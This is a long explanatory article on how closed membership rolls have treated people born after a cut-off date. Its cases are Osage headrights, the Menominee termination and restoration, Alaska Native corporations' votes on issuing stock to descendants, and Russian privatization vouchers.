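Such a bill would help owners who want to return their headrights. Taking them from unwilling owners would be much harder, because a headright is property and the government would probably have to pay for it, as it did for fractional interests in land.

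Returned headrights could do more for later-born Osages than any other change now under discussion. If the Nation kept them instead of selling them to individuals, their income could pay for schools or clinics that serve every citizen, without reducing any Osage holder's payment. With an annual payout of $22.29 million, 557 headrights would bring in about $5.6 million, or nearly $280 for each of 20,000 citizens. But institutions would first have to give up income they are legally entitled to keep.

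In June 2025 the Nation also asked to take over the federal government's work on leases, permits and production, and to give it to the Minerals Council. KGOU's *Osage Nation seeks full control of minerals estate amid federal cuts* (2025) reported that the uncertain future of the Bureau of Indian Affairs had prompted the request. The plan would not change who received the money. Standing Bear said it had "nothing to do with headright income", according to Verified News Network's *ON Congress to consider Standing Bear's plan for Mineral Estate*.

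### The Menominee roll of 1954

In the 1950s Congress ended its recognition of some tribes and its supervision of their property, a policy called termination. The Menominee, who owned a large forest and a sawmill, were among the first. Senator Arthur Watkins told them they had to accept termination before they could receive $1,500 each from their own funds.

Members voted for termination by show of hands. The Menominee Indian Tribe of Wisconsin says that the vote represented only about 5% of its 3,200 enrolled members, and that many of those voters thought they had no other way to get the money. A later council meeting unanimously rejected termination, but President Eisenhower signed the act on 17 June 1954.

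The Menominee act closed the roll at midnight that day and excluded later births in the same words as the Klamath law. Unlike the Osage act, it gave parents no time to have a baby before the cut-off. The final roll, published in December 1957, had 3,270 names (Bureau of Indian Affairs, 1957). Officials took three and a half years to settle who was on it, but children born during that time were still excluded.

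The termination act, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Menominee Tribe of Wisconsin*, gave each person on the roll a personal interest in the tribe's property. The owner could leave it to heirs but could sell it only under rules the tribe adopted. Congress postponed the end of federal supervision several times, finally to 30 April 1961. The tribe's land and mill then went to a new company, Menominee Enterprises.

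Each person on the Menominee roll received 100 shares in the company and a $3,000 bond that paid 4%, or $120, a year. Shareholders voted for the trustees of a voting trust, who held the stock and chose the company's directors. A Milwaukee bank voted on behalf of enrolled children, whereas among the Osage a child's vote went unused.

A Menominee girl born in 1953 would have received the $1,500 payment, a bond and shares, and could have voted for trustees once she was old enough. Her brother, born in 1955, would have received none of these and could not have become a member of the tribe, although he might have inherited some of his parents' bonds and shares. Both would have lost federal Indian services in 1961, even though she was on the roll.

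### Reopening the Menominee roll

Termination went badly. The forest was now subject to property tax, the new county had few other taxpayers, and the company began selling lakeside lots to outsiders to raise money. In 1970 opponents formed Determination of Rights and Unity for Menominee Shareholders (DRUMS) to stop the land sales and restore the tribe. One of their leaders, Ada Deer, spent much of the next few years lobbying Congress.

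DRUMS could point out that, because the roll was closed, members' own children were not legally Menominee and the tribe would have no members left after the last person on the roll died. By June 1972 nobody under 18 was on it. This argument was likely to matter to the shareholders because many were parents of the excluded children. Osage holders in 2004 also had children without headrights, but far more of the people waiting for admission were distant relatives.

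Congress passed the Menominee Restoration Act on 22 December 1973, repealing the termination act and restoring federal recognition. The roll, closed since 1954, "is hereby declared open" (U.S. Code, *Menominee Restoration Committee*). Adults who descended from people on the roll and had at least one-quarter Menominee blood could vote for the committee that would run the tribe during the transition. The oldest people born after the cut-off date were 19 by then, so a few of them could vote immediately.

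The company's property was a separate problem because individuals now owned its stock. The Restoration Act allowed the Secretary of the Interior to take the assets back into trust for the tribe only if the company's directors transferred them, with any shareholder approval that Wisconsin law required. After the transfer in 1975, the land and forest were common property again, and members no longer needed shares to have a stake in them. The assets remained subject to the company's existing debts, so the transfer alone did not cancel what the company owed bondholders.

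The Osage therefore gave later-born members the vote but left the income with headright holders, while the Menominee ended individual shares. The Menominee approach did more for later-born people, but the Osage would have found it much harder to adopt. Menominee shares were only about twelve years old when Congress acted, and most holders were still members of the tribe. The company was struggling, so holders gave up little income, and they gained federal services and relief from property tax. Osage headrights had been paying families for almost a century by 2004. Outsiders owned a quarter of them and had no reason to trade their income for a stronger tribal government.

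Deer later became the federal official in charge of Indian affairs. In that post she was a defendant in *Fletcher v. United States*, where the government eventually argued that the wider Osage vote should stand.

According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the new Menominee roll included living people from the 1954 roll and only those descendants born after the cut-off date who had at least one-quarter Menominee blood. Suppose a woman on the 1954 roll had only Menominee ancestors, and she, her child and her grandchild all married people with none. Her child would have one-half Menominee blood and her grandchild one-quarter, so both could enroll. Her great-grandchild would have one-eighth and could not, whatever the date of birth. The Osage rule of descent would make that great-grandchild a citizen but would not provide a headright.

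## The 1971 cut-off in the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act created a closed roll of the first shareholders in the Native corporations. The roll left out anyone born after 18 December 1971, the day President Nixon signed the Act. Congress had also used the date of signing as the cut-off for the Menominee roll. Officials had until 18 December 1973 to complete the Alaska roll, four days before Congress reopened the Menominee one.

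### Land claims exchanged for shares

The act, now in the U.S. Code, ended all Native claims to land in Alaska that were based on long use and occupancy. It also ended hunting and fishing rights with the same basis, and any claims already before a court.

In return, Native-owned companies received $962.5 million and about 44 million acres, the latter according to the House Subcommittee on Indian, Insular and Alaska Native Affairs' *Legislative hearing on H.R. 2386* (2015). About 80,000 people enrolled. An equal division would have given each roughly $12,000 and 550 acres, somewhat less land than an Osage allottee received.

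Congress gave the land to corporations rather than to individuals or tribes. Twelve regional corporations covered the state, and about 200 village corporations held land around particular communities. A thirteenth regional corporation later served people living outside Alaska. Everyone on the roll received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received shares in a village corporation. Like the Osage arrangement for minerals, corporate ownership avoided the fractionation of land.

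To enroll, a person had to be a US citizen who was alive on the cut-off date and had at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry. Someone without proof of ancestry could still qualify if their village regarded them as Native and a village had regarded one of their parents as Native.

Applications were due by 30 March 1973. In January 1976 Congress gave people who had missed that deadline another year to apply, but it did not change the cut-off date. A woman who had never heard about enrollment could therefore join the roll in 1976, but her child born in January 1972 could not.

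### Why Congress chose a date

The enrollment section of the act gives no reason for the cut-off. Congress probably set it largely because it wanted a quick settlement. Oil companies had found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, and unsettled Native claims were delaying the pipeline and the state's selection of land. The act's statement of policy called for a quick and certain settlement that created no permanent racially defined institutions. Updating the roll every year would have required someone to keep deciding who was Native for as long as the Native corporations existed.

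Congress seems to have expected people born later to inherit stock. Holders could leave it by will, and if they left no will it passed to their heirs under state law. The original act did not let parents give stock to their children any sooner, so the wait could be long. A woman who was 25 in 1971 and lived to 80 would die in about 2026, when a daughter born in 1972 would be 54.

### The plan to allow sales in 1991

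For the first twenty years, shareholders could not sell their stock or borrow against it. After that, the corporations were to replace it with stock that anyone could buy, including people left off the roll and timber companies.

If a corporation had 4,000 shareholders with 100 shares each, an outside company offering $60 a share could buy just over half the stock for about $12 million, even if the corporation's land were worth many times as much. Each seller would get $6,000, which could be hard to refuse in a village with few paid jobs. Shareholders who wanted to keep the land might sell too, for fear of being left with a minority stake in a company run by outsiders. Lenders could also take shares from people who fell behind on their debts.

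Alaska Natives feared losing their land to buyers, as many allottees on reservations had. A sale would have harmed people born later more than their parents, because the parents would have received the money. Their children would have inherited no stake in the land and only whatever money was left.

### The 1987 amendments

Congress changed the plan before the twenty years were up, through the *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988), which President Reagan signed on 3 February 1988. Congress acknowledged that Natives disagreed about how well the corporations suited village life, and it let each corporation's shareholders decide when to allow share sales and "whether Natives born after December 18, 1971, should participate in the settlement".

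The ban on selling stock now continues unless shareholders vote to end it. But holders may give stock to their children, grandchildren, great-grandchildren, nieces and nephews, so a daughter born in 1972 no longer has to wait until her mother dies to receive shares from her.

Under the amendments, an heir who is neither Native nor descended from a Native can receive dividends on inherited stock but cannot vote it. The voting rights return if the heir transfers the stock to a Native relative. A corporation can also arrange to buy such stock at fair value if the previous holder died without a will.

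For people born later, the most important change was the power to issue new shares. A regional corporation may give or sell them to Natives born after the cut-off date, to people who were eligible for the original roll but missed it, and to Natives aged 65 or over. No one can receive more than 100 of these shares, although a person may also have inherited others. The U.S. Congress' amended *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act* (1971) applies the same rules to village corporations. Carrie Berntsen's brother got shares in both his regional and his village corporation in 1971. To get new shares in both, she would have needed a favorable vote in each.

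Including elders in a new stock issue lets a board offer older voters a benefit. If a corporation doubles its total number of shares and profits stay the same, an elder who goes from 100 shares to 200 keeps the same total dividend, while middle-aged holders who receive no new stock lose half of theirs.

### Life-only and non-voting shares

A corporation can issue the new stock for the holder's lifetime only, cancelling the shares at death without paying the family. Suppose a corporation distributes $2 million a year on 400,000 original shares, or $5 a share. It then gives 100 life-only shares to each of 4,000 later-born people, which cuts the dividend to $2.50. If it admits nobody else, the dividend returns to $5 once all the newcomers have died. The original shares never lapse, so their owners' heirs receive the higher dividend.

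If the corporation also enrolls each later generation, the dividend won't recover, but life-only stock still limits dilution because the new shares last only as long as their recipients live. If the shares were inheritable, every generation of 4,000 people would permanently add 400,000 shares.

The cancellation rule would still apply if the ban on sales ended. A buyer could then own stock that became worthless when its original recipient died, so anyone offering a price would have to guess how long that person would live.

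Existing shareholders can keep control of a corporation even if they agree to share the dividends. The 1987 amendments let a corporation give its current shareholders additional stock with more votes per share than ordinary stock. If it does this before admitting people born later, only the earlier shareholders get the extra votes. U.S. Code's *Regional Corporations* shows that Congress has since also let a corporation give newcomers limited votes or none, and stop them from giving their stock away. Someone in Carrie's position could therefore receive dividends but have no vote for the directors.

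### The 1992 extension to descendants

The 1987 amendments kept the original definition of a Native, including the one-quarter ancestry rule. Descendants with less Native ancestry could inherit stock and vote it, but they generally could not receive new shares, even if their corporation wanted to include them.

In 1992 Congress let corporations issue new stock to later-born descendants of Natives as well. The law sets no minimum ancestry for descendants and includes people adopted as children by a Native or a descendant. Under the statute, admitting descendants is a separate choice, made "at the further option of the Corporation". A corporation can open its stock to every descendant, as the Osage did with citizenship, or keep a one-quarter rule like the one the Menominee adopted.

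### Who votes on new shares

Later-born people who own no stock cannot vote on whether to admit them. The board normally proposes the change, and the existing shareholders decide.

Under the 1987 amendments, a proposal needed a majority of all the votes in the corporation, and the corporation could raise the requirement to as much as two-thirds. Not voting therefore had the same effect as voting no: if the holders of only 60% of the votes took part, more than five-sixths of those votes had to be in favor. In 2006, Congress lowered the requirement to a majority of the shares represented at the meeting, in person or by proxy, unless the corporation has set a higher one.

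Holders of new stock receive certain payments, which come partly from timber and mineral revenue that the regions share, only if a majority of the holders already entitled to them agree in a separate vote. Existing shareholders could therefore give newcomers ordinary dividends but keep these payments for themselves.

The amendments also fix how the regional corporations divide their shared revenue, regardless of any new stock they issue. A region that enrolls thousands of children gets no more of this revenue, so its own shareholders bear the cost of admitting them, and no region can gain at the others' expense by adding members.

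Congress expected some shareholders to sue. After *Hodel v. Irving*, an existing holder could argue that giving away new stock took property without payment. Under the amendments, anyone challenging free or cheap stock on constitutional grounds had one year from the shareholders' vote to sue, and had to ask a court to intervene before the corporation issued the stock. The corporation had to wait at least 14 days after the vote before issuing it. Congress also barred courts from ordering the United States to pay damages in such cases.

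Leaving the choice to shareholders made it less likely that Congress would have to compensate anyone, but it gave the decision to the people whose income would fall if new shareholders were admitted. Votes normally go with shares, so the largest holders have the most votes and also face the largest fall in income. A man born in 1980 who had inherited 200 shares could vote against admitting his cousin, born the same year, who had inherited none. Many other holders are parents of the people seeking admission, and may accept a smaller check so that their children can have one. The result depends heavily on how many holders have later-born children and how many of those children have already inherited stock.

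### Five communities left out in 1971

The act listed the communities in southeast Alaska that could form corporations and provided no way for others there to qualify. Haines, Ketchikan, Petersburg, Tenakee and Wrangell were not on the list and never received land for corporations of their own. Their Native residents could enroll in Sealaska, the regional corporation, which counts 4,400 of these "landless" shareholders (Sealaska).

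People disagree about why Congress left these five towns out. Congress ordered a study in 1993, and University of Alaska researchers reported the next year that neither the act nor its conference report clearly explained the omission. The Juneau Independent's *‘Landless Natives’ is back…and should be opposed* argues that Congress had considered the towns, and that they didn't qualify because most of their residents were not Native. But the act let Juneau and Sitka form corporations as historically Native places, even though they no longer counted as villages.

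Bills now before Congress would let each of the five communities form an "urban corporation" and receive 23,040 acres of the Tongass National Forest, or about 115,000 acres in all. Sealaska would own the minerals underneath. KFSK's *Sen. Murkowski's landless bill passes through Senate committee* (2026) reported that opponents object that this would privatize public land. The House bill would keep the land open to the public for noncommercial hunting, fishing and recreation, subject to reasonable restrictions.

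The text in the U.S. Congress record of the House debate provides new land but keeps the original roll. It gives 100 shares to each Native who enrolled to one of the five communities under the 1971 act and became a Sealaska shareholder. The youngest people on that roll turn 55 on 18 December 2026. People born later get shares only if they inherited Sealaska stock from someone who originally enrolled to one of the communities and did not belong to a village or urban corporation. They get one new share for each share they inherited.

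Suppose Ruth and her brother both enrolled in Wrangell. The brother gave 50 of his Sealaska shares to his son, then died and left the other 50 to his daughter. Assume everyone in the family has at least one-quarter Native ancestry.

| Person | Sealaska shares | Shares in the new Wrangell corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, born 1950 | 100 | 100 |
| Ruth's son, born 1975 | 0 | 0 |
| Her brother's daughter, born 1975, who inherited 50 shares | 50 | 50 |
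| Her brother's son, born 1978, who received 50 shares as a gift | 50 | 0 |

The nephew gets nothing because the bill covers inheritance but not gifts. Read literally, it also excludes a child whose shares passed by inheritance from an enrolled grandmother to a mother born in 1972 and then to the child. The mother never enrolled, so the child did not inherit from an original enrollee. An heir with less than one-quarter Native ancestry could be left out too, because the clause covers "a Native" but, unlike other parts of the act, does not add descendants. Officials might interpret these provisions more generously, but Congress could easily correct the wording before the bill becomes law.

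Once the new corporations exist, they could issue shares to people born after the cut-off under the same rules as the other corporations, but shareholders whose dividends might fall would have to vote for it. Congress could include these people much more easily now, because the new corporations have no shareholders yet. Including them would still leave people on the 1970s roll with less than the bill currently promises, and some of those on the roll have waited most of their lives for it.

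Each corporation could also set up a trust for health, education and welfare. The trust's income would go first to elders and minor children among the enrollees and their descendants, and then to all other enrollees. A later-born child could therefore receive support until adulthood and then nothing until old age. Ruth's son, who is 51, might not qualify as either a child or an elder.

The House passed its bill, H.R. 41, on 2 June 2026. Its sponsor, Alaska congressman Nick Begich, said that his predecessors had introduced such a bill ten times without the House passing it. The Senate counterpart, the *Alaska Native Landless Equity Act* (2025), contained the same rules on shares as introduced by Senators Lisa Murkowski and Dan Sullivan. A Senate committee approved it by voice vote on 16 July. In Alaska Native News' *Landless Bill Advances from Senate Committee* (2026), Murkowski responds to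 people who regard the 1971 settlement as "One and done" by saying that Congress still had to make sure the settlement's terms provided the opportunities it had promised.

Both bills would correct an omission from 1971 without changing the cut-off date, much as Congress did for the Dawes Rolls in 1914.

On 22 October 2026, Begich told the Alaska Federation of Natives that the Senate had not yet passed the legislation, according to Alaska News' *Begich tells AFN Southcentral Foundation land transfer is law* (2026). If the legislation does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

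## Alaska Native corporations vote on later-born descendants

Shareholders in nine of Alaska's twelve regional corporations have voted to issue new shares to people born after 18 December 1971. Three of the nine voted within eight days of one another in October 2025. White reports the total in *A Tradition of Belonging* and adds that "several" village corporations have done the same. In 2021, Nathaniel Herz of Alaska Public Media found that about a dozen of some 200 regional and village corporations had done so. At least two more village corporations have voted yes since then, but most village corporations probably still have a closed roll.

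*Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair, 2016) lists the first six regional corporations to admit people born after the cut-off date. For those six, the table gives the year each amended its articles of incorporation.

| Corporation | New shares approved | Shares for each newcomer | Native ancestry required | Shareholders before | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Slope | 1990 | Life-only | None | 3,700 | 8,000 (late 1990s) |
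| Doyon | 1992 | 30 in childhood, 70 at 18, life-only | One-quarter | 9,000 | Nearly 14,000 (late 1990s) |
| NANA | 1992 | 50 or 100, life-only | One-quarter | 4,900 | More than 15,000 |
| Sealaska | 2007 | 100, life-only | One-quarter until 2022, then none | Over 17,000 | More than 27,000 (2026) |
| Ahtna | 2008 | 30 in childhood, 70 as an adult | One-quarter | – | – |
| Calista | 2015 | – | None | 13,000 | Over 34,000 (2021) |
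| Bering Straits | 2025 | 50, life-only | None | Almost 8,300 | – |
| Bristol Bay | 2025 | 20, life-only | None | 12,000 | – |
| Chugach | 2025 | 50 | None | – | – |
| Koniag | Not approved | – | – | 3,400 (1970s) | More than 4,700 (2025) |
| Aleut | Not approved | – | – | 3,249 (1970s) | – |
| Cook Inlet | Not approved | – | – | 6,280 (1970s) | More than 9,500 |

The ancestry entries for Ahtna and Doyon are inferred from their absence among the regional corporations reported to have dropped the one-quarter rule. KTOO (2022) reported that Sealaska was the third to drop it, and Sealaska named the other two as Calista and Arctic Slope.

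Some of these votes admitted only part of the later-born population. According to Chugach's *Opening the Rolls*, the corporation will issue up to 100,000 shares to the children of its original shareholders. Each child can receive 50 shares, which is enough for 2,000 people, and Chugach advises them to apply promptly. Grandchildren cannot enroll. Doyon's first enrollment excluded anyone born after 1992, but by 2021 it was issuing shares to descendants at birth.

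A person can receive new stock from only one regional corporation and cannot switch later. If a baby's mother is from a Doyon family and the father is from a NANA family, the parents may have to choose between the two corporations for the child.

### What new shares cost existing holders

In Brown's example, doubling the number of shareholders to 8,000 cuts each payment from $250 to $125. To pay everyone $250, the corporation would have to double its payout to $2 million. In general, the payment on each share rises only if the total payout grows by a larger percentage than the number of shares.

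Boards can reduce the cost by giving newcomers fewer shares. Suppose 4,000 original shareholders hold 100 shares each, 4,000 newcomers join at once, and the payout then grows by 5% a year.

| Shares for each newcomer | Original holder's first payment | Newcomer's first payment | Payout needed to restore $250 | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $125 | $125 | $2 million | 14 |
| 50 | $167 | $83 | $1.5 million | 8 |
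| 20 | $208 | $42 | $1.2 million | 4 |

Original shareholders still bear a cost after their payments recover, because 14 years of the same growth would have raised those payments to about $500 if the corporation had admitted nobody. A board that aims only to keep dividends from falling can therefore still leave existing holders worse off than they would have been without the new shareholders.

Bristol Bay Native Corporation, in southwest Alaska, had that aim when it proposed giving each descendant 20 life-only shares. Its chief executive, Jason Metrokin, explained the plan in KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025). About 12,000 people may qualify, which would add 240,000 shares to the roughly 550,000 issued in the 1970s. If the total payout did not grow, each share would earn about 30% less.

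Metrokin told White that about two-thirds of those 12,000 people already own shares that relatives gave or left them. They would lose income on their old shares but gain 20 new ones. Someone with 46 shares would about break even, and the average holder has around 45. Original shareholders who had kept all 100 shares would lose the most. If Metrokin's estimate is right, the number of shareholders would rise by only about a third, to 16,000, although he expected it to roughly double.

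Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024) found support for opening the roll at 27% in 1984, 47% in 1994, 69% in 2014 and 72% in 2024. The surveys differed, and half of the respondents in 2014 said their support depended on it not hurting dividends. A change in who held shares may help explain why opinion changed. By 2024, about 60% of shareholders had received their shares by gift or inheritance, and many of them could expect new shares themselves or had relatives without any.

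On 4 October 2025, about 86% of the votes cast favored admission. Metrokin put participation at around 60%, so the yes votes were about half of all the votes in the corporation. Under the law before 2006, which required a majority of all votes, the measure might not have passed.

Bering Straits Native Corporation, based in Nome, approved 50 shares for each descendant on the same day. It will enroll descendants at any age, while Sealaska makes them wait until they are 18. Before the vote, the corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025) said the number of shareholders would probably triple within five years. It warned that payments per share might fall and that original shares would lose voting strength. The corporation's *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025) announced that the resolution had passed but gave no vote totals.

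### Sealaska's two votes

When Brown wrote in the late 1990s, Sealaska had more than 16,000 shareholders, only 900 of whom had become shareholders through gifts. An advisory vote on admitting later-born people had split nearly evenly. Ethan Petticrew, a shareholder living in the Aleutian Islands, said the corporate system had "made us greedy" and imagined his ancestors asking why the children weren't being let in.

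Shareholders approved new stock in 2007. Sealaska's *Life Estate Enrollment* describes three classes, all of which end when the holder dies:

- Class D is for adults born after the cut-off date who descend from an original shareholder.
- Class L is for people who qualified for the 1971 roll but never got onto it.
- Class E is for original shareholders who have reached 65.

Joe Nelson, a lawyer for Sealaska at the time and later its board chair, told Herz that the elders' stock was meant to protect original shareholders from dilution. Each elder receives 100 extra nonvoting shares.

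At first, Class D applicants needed one-quarter Native ancestry. Nelson, whose younger sister had missed the 1971 cut-off, told KTOO that the ancestry rule was dividing families and would leave few eligible descendants within a few generations. Shareholders voted to drop it in June 2022, but about 40% did not support the change.

One opponent was Vikki Mata, who had been Sealaska's spokeswoman when Brown reported on the earlier debate. She said the change would reduce current shareholders' dividends and voting power. She also objected that shareholders had only six weeks to consider it, at a time when food and fuel prices were rising and "every dollar counts" for elders and others on fixed incomes.

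Angela Michaud, a member of Sealaska's board, was the first person to enroll after the vote. She had owned one share, a gift from her grandmother, and received 100 more. Her four children will each be able to claim 100 shares at 18. She can leave them her original share, but the other 100 will lapse when she dies. If her new shares had been inheritable and her children could not enroll, an equal division would have given each child about 25. Life-only shares therefore give each generation a full holding only if the corporation keeps enrolling people.

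Sealaska predicted that the looser rule would make about 15,000 more people eligible over 20 years. It had over 17,000 shareholders in November 2007, according to Senate testimony by Wolfe (2007), one of its managers. It had 23,000 by the 2022 vote and over 27,000 by mid-2026, according to Alaska Native News' *Sealaska Announces Results of 2026 Annual Election* (2026).

The loss of voting power that Mata described is substantial. Sealaska (2026) reported counting 1,643,466 shares in its June election, about 60% of all voting shares, which implies a total of about 2.7 million. The original stock was probably 1.5 or 1.6 million shares, so people who enrolled later now have roughly two-fifths of the votes. *Sealaska announces results for board of directors election* (2019) reported that they gained a representative on the board that year, when Barbara Blake became the first "shareholder descendant"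 to win a seat. She was also the youngest director Sealaska had ever had.

### Older relatives still shut out

Dropping the ancestry rule did not help people born on or before the cut-off date who have less than one-quarter Native ancestry, because Congress's 1992 extension to descendants covered only people born after that date.

Suppose a woman with one-quarter Native ancestry became an original Sealaska shareholder and had two daughters with a man who was not Native. Both daughters have one-eighth Native ancestry. The younger, born in 1973, can now receive 100 shares. The elder, born in 1970, had too little Native ancestry to enroll in the 1970s and was born too early to enroll now. She can get shares only if a relative gives or leaves her some.

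Sealaska's *An Update for Ineligible Descendants* explains that admitting people like her would require Congress to amend the law and shareholders to vote again. Sealaska thought it "highly unlikely" that the other regional corporations would support an amendment, since half had not authorized any stock for descendants. After the October 2025 votes, only three still had not authorized any. That may make an amendment easier, although a corporation that has admitted its own descendants has no particular reason to spend money lobbying for Sealaska's.

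### Corporations that refused or waited

Goldbelt, the Native corporation in Juneau, put three proposals to its shareholders in 1995: new stock for elders, for later-born Natives and for people left off the original roll. Shareholders rejected all three. The board then brought back only the elders' proposal. A member of a shareholder committee hoped that separating the issues would give people "the confidence to pass the amendment", according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Sierra v Goldbelt, Inc* (2001). The elders' proposal passed in 1997 by 144,485 votes to 71,862.

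In 2016, the Aleut Corporation's board decided that the corporation must earn $15 million in net income for four consecutive years before the board would consider an advisory vote, so one bad year could restart the four-year count. Aleut Corporation's *A Note On Open Enrollment* (2020) reported that 678 people had received shares as gifts in the meantime.

Koniag, the regional corporation for the Kodiak area, was still surveying its shareholders in October 2025, according to *Kodiak's regional Native corporation is growing its shareholders, dividends & finances* (Hovey, 2025). Koniag had voted in 2012 to issue shares to people who had missed the original enrollment, but not to those born too late for it.

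In 2017, shareholders of Ukpeaġvik Iñupiat Corporation (UIC), the village corporation in Utqiagvik, passed a ballot proposal recommending stock for descendants, but a decision took another five years. The board formed a committee, and UIC's chief executive, Delbert Rexford, later explained that the proposal had not settled what rights the new stock should carry. He wrote that enrollment involved "many aspects beyond land rights alone". Fear of smaller dividends was probably not the main obstacle, because UIC's yearly dividend had exceeded $1,000 only twice in six years.

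Shareholders of Ukpeaġvik Iñupiat Corporation approved Class "B" stock on 3 December 2022. Under the corporation's *Class "B" Stock Application Instructions* (2023), adult children and grandchildren of original shareholders can each receive 50 shares. Children could apply from January 2023 and grandchildren from January 2025. Great-grandchildren do not qualify.

Justin Gatten, who was renting a Quonset hut near Utqiagvik in 2021, had inherited ten shares from his mother. If she was an original shareholder, he could have applied in 2023 and raised his holding to 60. It is less clear whether the extra shares would get him a place to build, because the application instructions do not mention house lots. He already had two lots from his grandparents, but neither had road access, and the only lots UIC had offered in exchange were beside the town's sewage lagoon.

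Small corporations can find the process hard to afford. Nathan McCowan, who chaired the association of village corporations, told Herz that they have to hire consultants, actuaries and lawyers before a vote. He suggested that Congress pay for this, since it had created the problem. After a six-year debate, shareholders at Kuukpik, a village corporation on the North Slope, approved 50 shares for each descendant, plus five more every year for a decade.

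### Relatives on both sides

Gerad Godfrey, who was born in 1972, had older siblings who owned shares in a Native corporation, but as a boy he had none. When his father ran for the corporation's board and asked him to help stuff campaign envelopes, he refused, saying, "It's not my Native corporation." Yet in 2021 Godfrey opposed new shares and had not given any of his own to his children. He thought that going without had made him more involved once he inherited stock.

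Others thought children were too young to own stock. Gene Makurin, a former head of the village corporation in Unalaska, told Brown that children would not understand the shares or the corporation, and he disliked the idea of smaller dividends.

Gatten said he was grateful to the original shareholders and would shake every survivor's hand. "But do you deserve a dollar amount?" he asked. "I don't think that's fair." Nelson thought the focus on dilution was "a very Western, normal corporation way of thinking" and argued that a Native corporation should act in the interests of later generations.

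Meghan Sullivan of Indian Country Today interviewed Ayyu Qassataq, an Iñupiaq woman who was born after the cut-off date and had recently received a few shares from her mother. The gift allowed her to vote, and she said it had "lit a fire" in her to open the corporations to others. She asked who would make their decisions in a hundred years, when the original shareholders were gone.

Thom Leonard, Calista's communications director, was born two months before the cut-off date. He could enroll as an original shareholder, but his younger siblings had to wait until Calista opened its roll in 2015. Alix Lacey, who enrolled as a descendant of her grandmother, told Sullivan that the corporation sent her dividends and helped pay for her education.

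A few shares can matter even if they pay little. Hallie Bissett's three shares in Cook Inlet Region Inc. allowed her to win a seat on its board. Descendants with no shares cannot vote or receive dividends, and at UIC in 2021 they could not get house lots either.

Many descendants without shares can still get help with education or find work at a corporation. Koniag pays up to $1,000 toward camps and training for shareholders and descendants aged 3 to 18. The Aleut Corporation offers scholarships and youth programs to descendants who register with it, but in 2020 only 251 had done so. Cook Inlet Region Inc. (CIRI) also registers descendants to check whether they qualify for particular programs.

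Some corporations have gained many shareholders through gifts and inheritance. Bristol Bay grew from about 5,500 shareholders to 12,000 before it issued any stock to descendants. But average holdings fell from 60 to 70 shares in the 1980s and 1990s to around 45. A person still needed a relative who had shares and was willing to part with them.

### Dividends, turnout and age after admission

Much of the evidence on dividends comes from the corporations' own officers. A Doyon vice president told Brown that admitting children had not dramatically reduced dividends, because the children received only 30 shares at first. An Arctic Slope officer said higher profits had kept its dividends from falling, but Arctic Slope was one of the most profitable regional corporations, so dividends might have fallen at others.

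Measuring the effect properly would require comparing dividends per share over the same years at corporations that admitted descendants and at those that did not. Even that comparison could understate how much admission reduced dividends, because boards may wait for profitable years before they hold a vote, as the Aleut board planned to do. Bering Straits announced its highest regular payout, $13.50 a share, in 2026, but that was also the first year its new descendants could enroll.

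Admitting descendants can also make it harder to hold a valid shareholders' meeting. Alaska law normally requires holders of a majority of the voting shares to take part, in person or by proxy, though a corporation may lower this to one-third. Blair notes that this requirement is harder to meet with more shareholders, and that many corporations already offer door prizes to raise turnout. Partly for this reason, Calista gave new shareholders votes only from age 18. At Sealaska, 58.6% of voting shares took part in 2025 and 60.5% in 2026. A corporation with thousands of new shareholders can therefore still reach a majority, but we would need turnout figures from before 2007 to tell whether admission lowered participation.

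New stock probably makes the average shareholder younger, especially where children can enroll. But some corporations' shareholders were getting younger without it. Metrokin told White that Bristol Bay had a large and growing group of shareholders aged 18 to 35, who had received their shares from relatives.

### Payments for elders and original shareholders

Goldbelt's elder stock gave original shareholders a benefit that later-born people could never receive. The corporation planned to issue 100 shares to each original shareholder at 65 and immediately buy the shares back for $1,000. Original shareholders qualified even if they had given away their stock, but people who had inherited stock did not. Pat Sierra, a shareholder, sued, arguing that the plan took money from Goldbelt's current owners. In 2001 the Alaska Supreme Court held that federal law allowed a corporation to favor original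 shareholders in this way.

Chugach combined a benefit of this kind with the admission of later-born descendants. In 2037 it will give 50 non-voting shares to original shareholders who are at least 65 by 1 January of that year. Every original shareholder still alive will qualify, because all were born by 18 December 1971. The new shares will dilute payments to newcomers who received their first 50 shares in 2027.

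Other corporations pay cash to older original shareholders. In October 2025 Koniag paid $1,200 to each original shareholder aged 62 or over. Olgoonik, the village corporation in Wainwright on the Arctic coast, authorized payments of $1,250 by 23 October 2026, according to Alaska News' *Olgoonik Corporation approves elder distribution for original shareholders 60 and older* (2026). Recipients had to be at least 60 and to have received 100 shares directly from the corporation, either in the original enrollment or later because they had missed it.

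An Olgoonik elder who has given 90 shares to her children still gets the full $1,250, which makes it easier for her to pass on stock during her life. Under the present rule, her children will not get the same payment in old age, even if they own 100 inherited shares. The oldest people born after the cut-off date will turn 60 in December 2031.

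## Citizen shares in state companies in Russia and Mongolia

Unlike Alaska, Russia let people sell what they received when it shared out its state companies in 1992, and millions did. Mongolia gave its citizens shares in a coal company in 2011 and 2012 and barred them from selling on the open market. Those shares still pay dividends, and nobody born after April 2012 received any.

### Russia's vouchers

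From October 1992, the Russian government offered every citizen, including children, a privatization voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. The cut-off date was 1 September 1992. More than 140 million people collected a voucher, which they could use to bid for shares at an auction, use toward shares in the company they worked for, put in an investment fund or sell. The vouchers were originally due to expire at the end of 1993, but this was extended to the middle of 1994.

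Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, had said that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars, but vouchers usually sold for about $4 to $20. Inflation was destroying people's savings, and few could judge what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. According to The Moscow Times (2011), many people sold their vouchers "for pennies, or even vodka or flour" to traders who later became oligarchs. Estimates vary, but people seem to have sold roughly a quarter to a third of the vouchers for cash.

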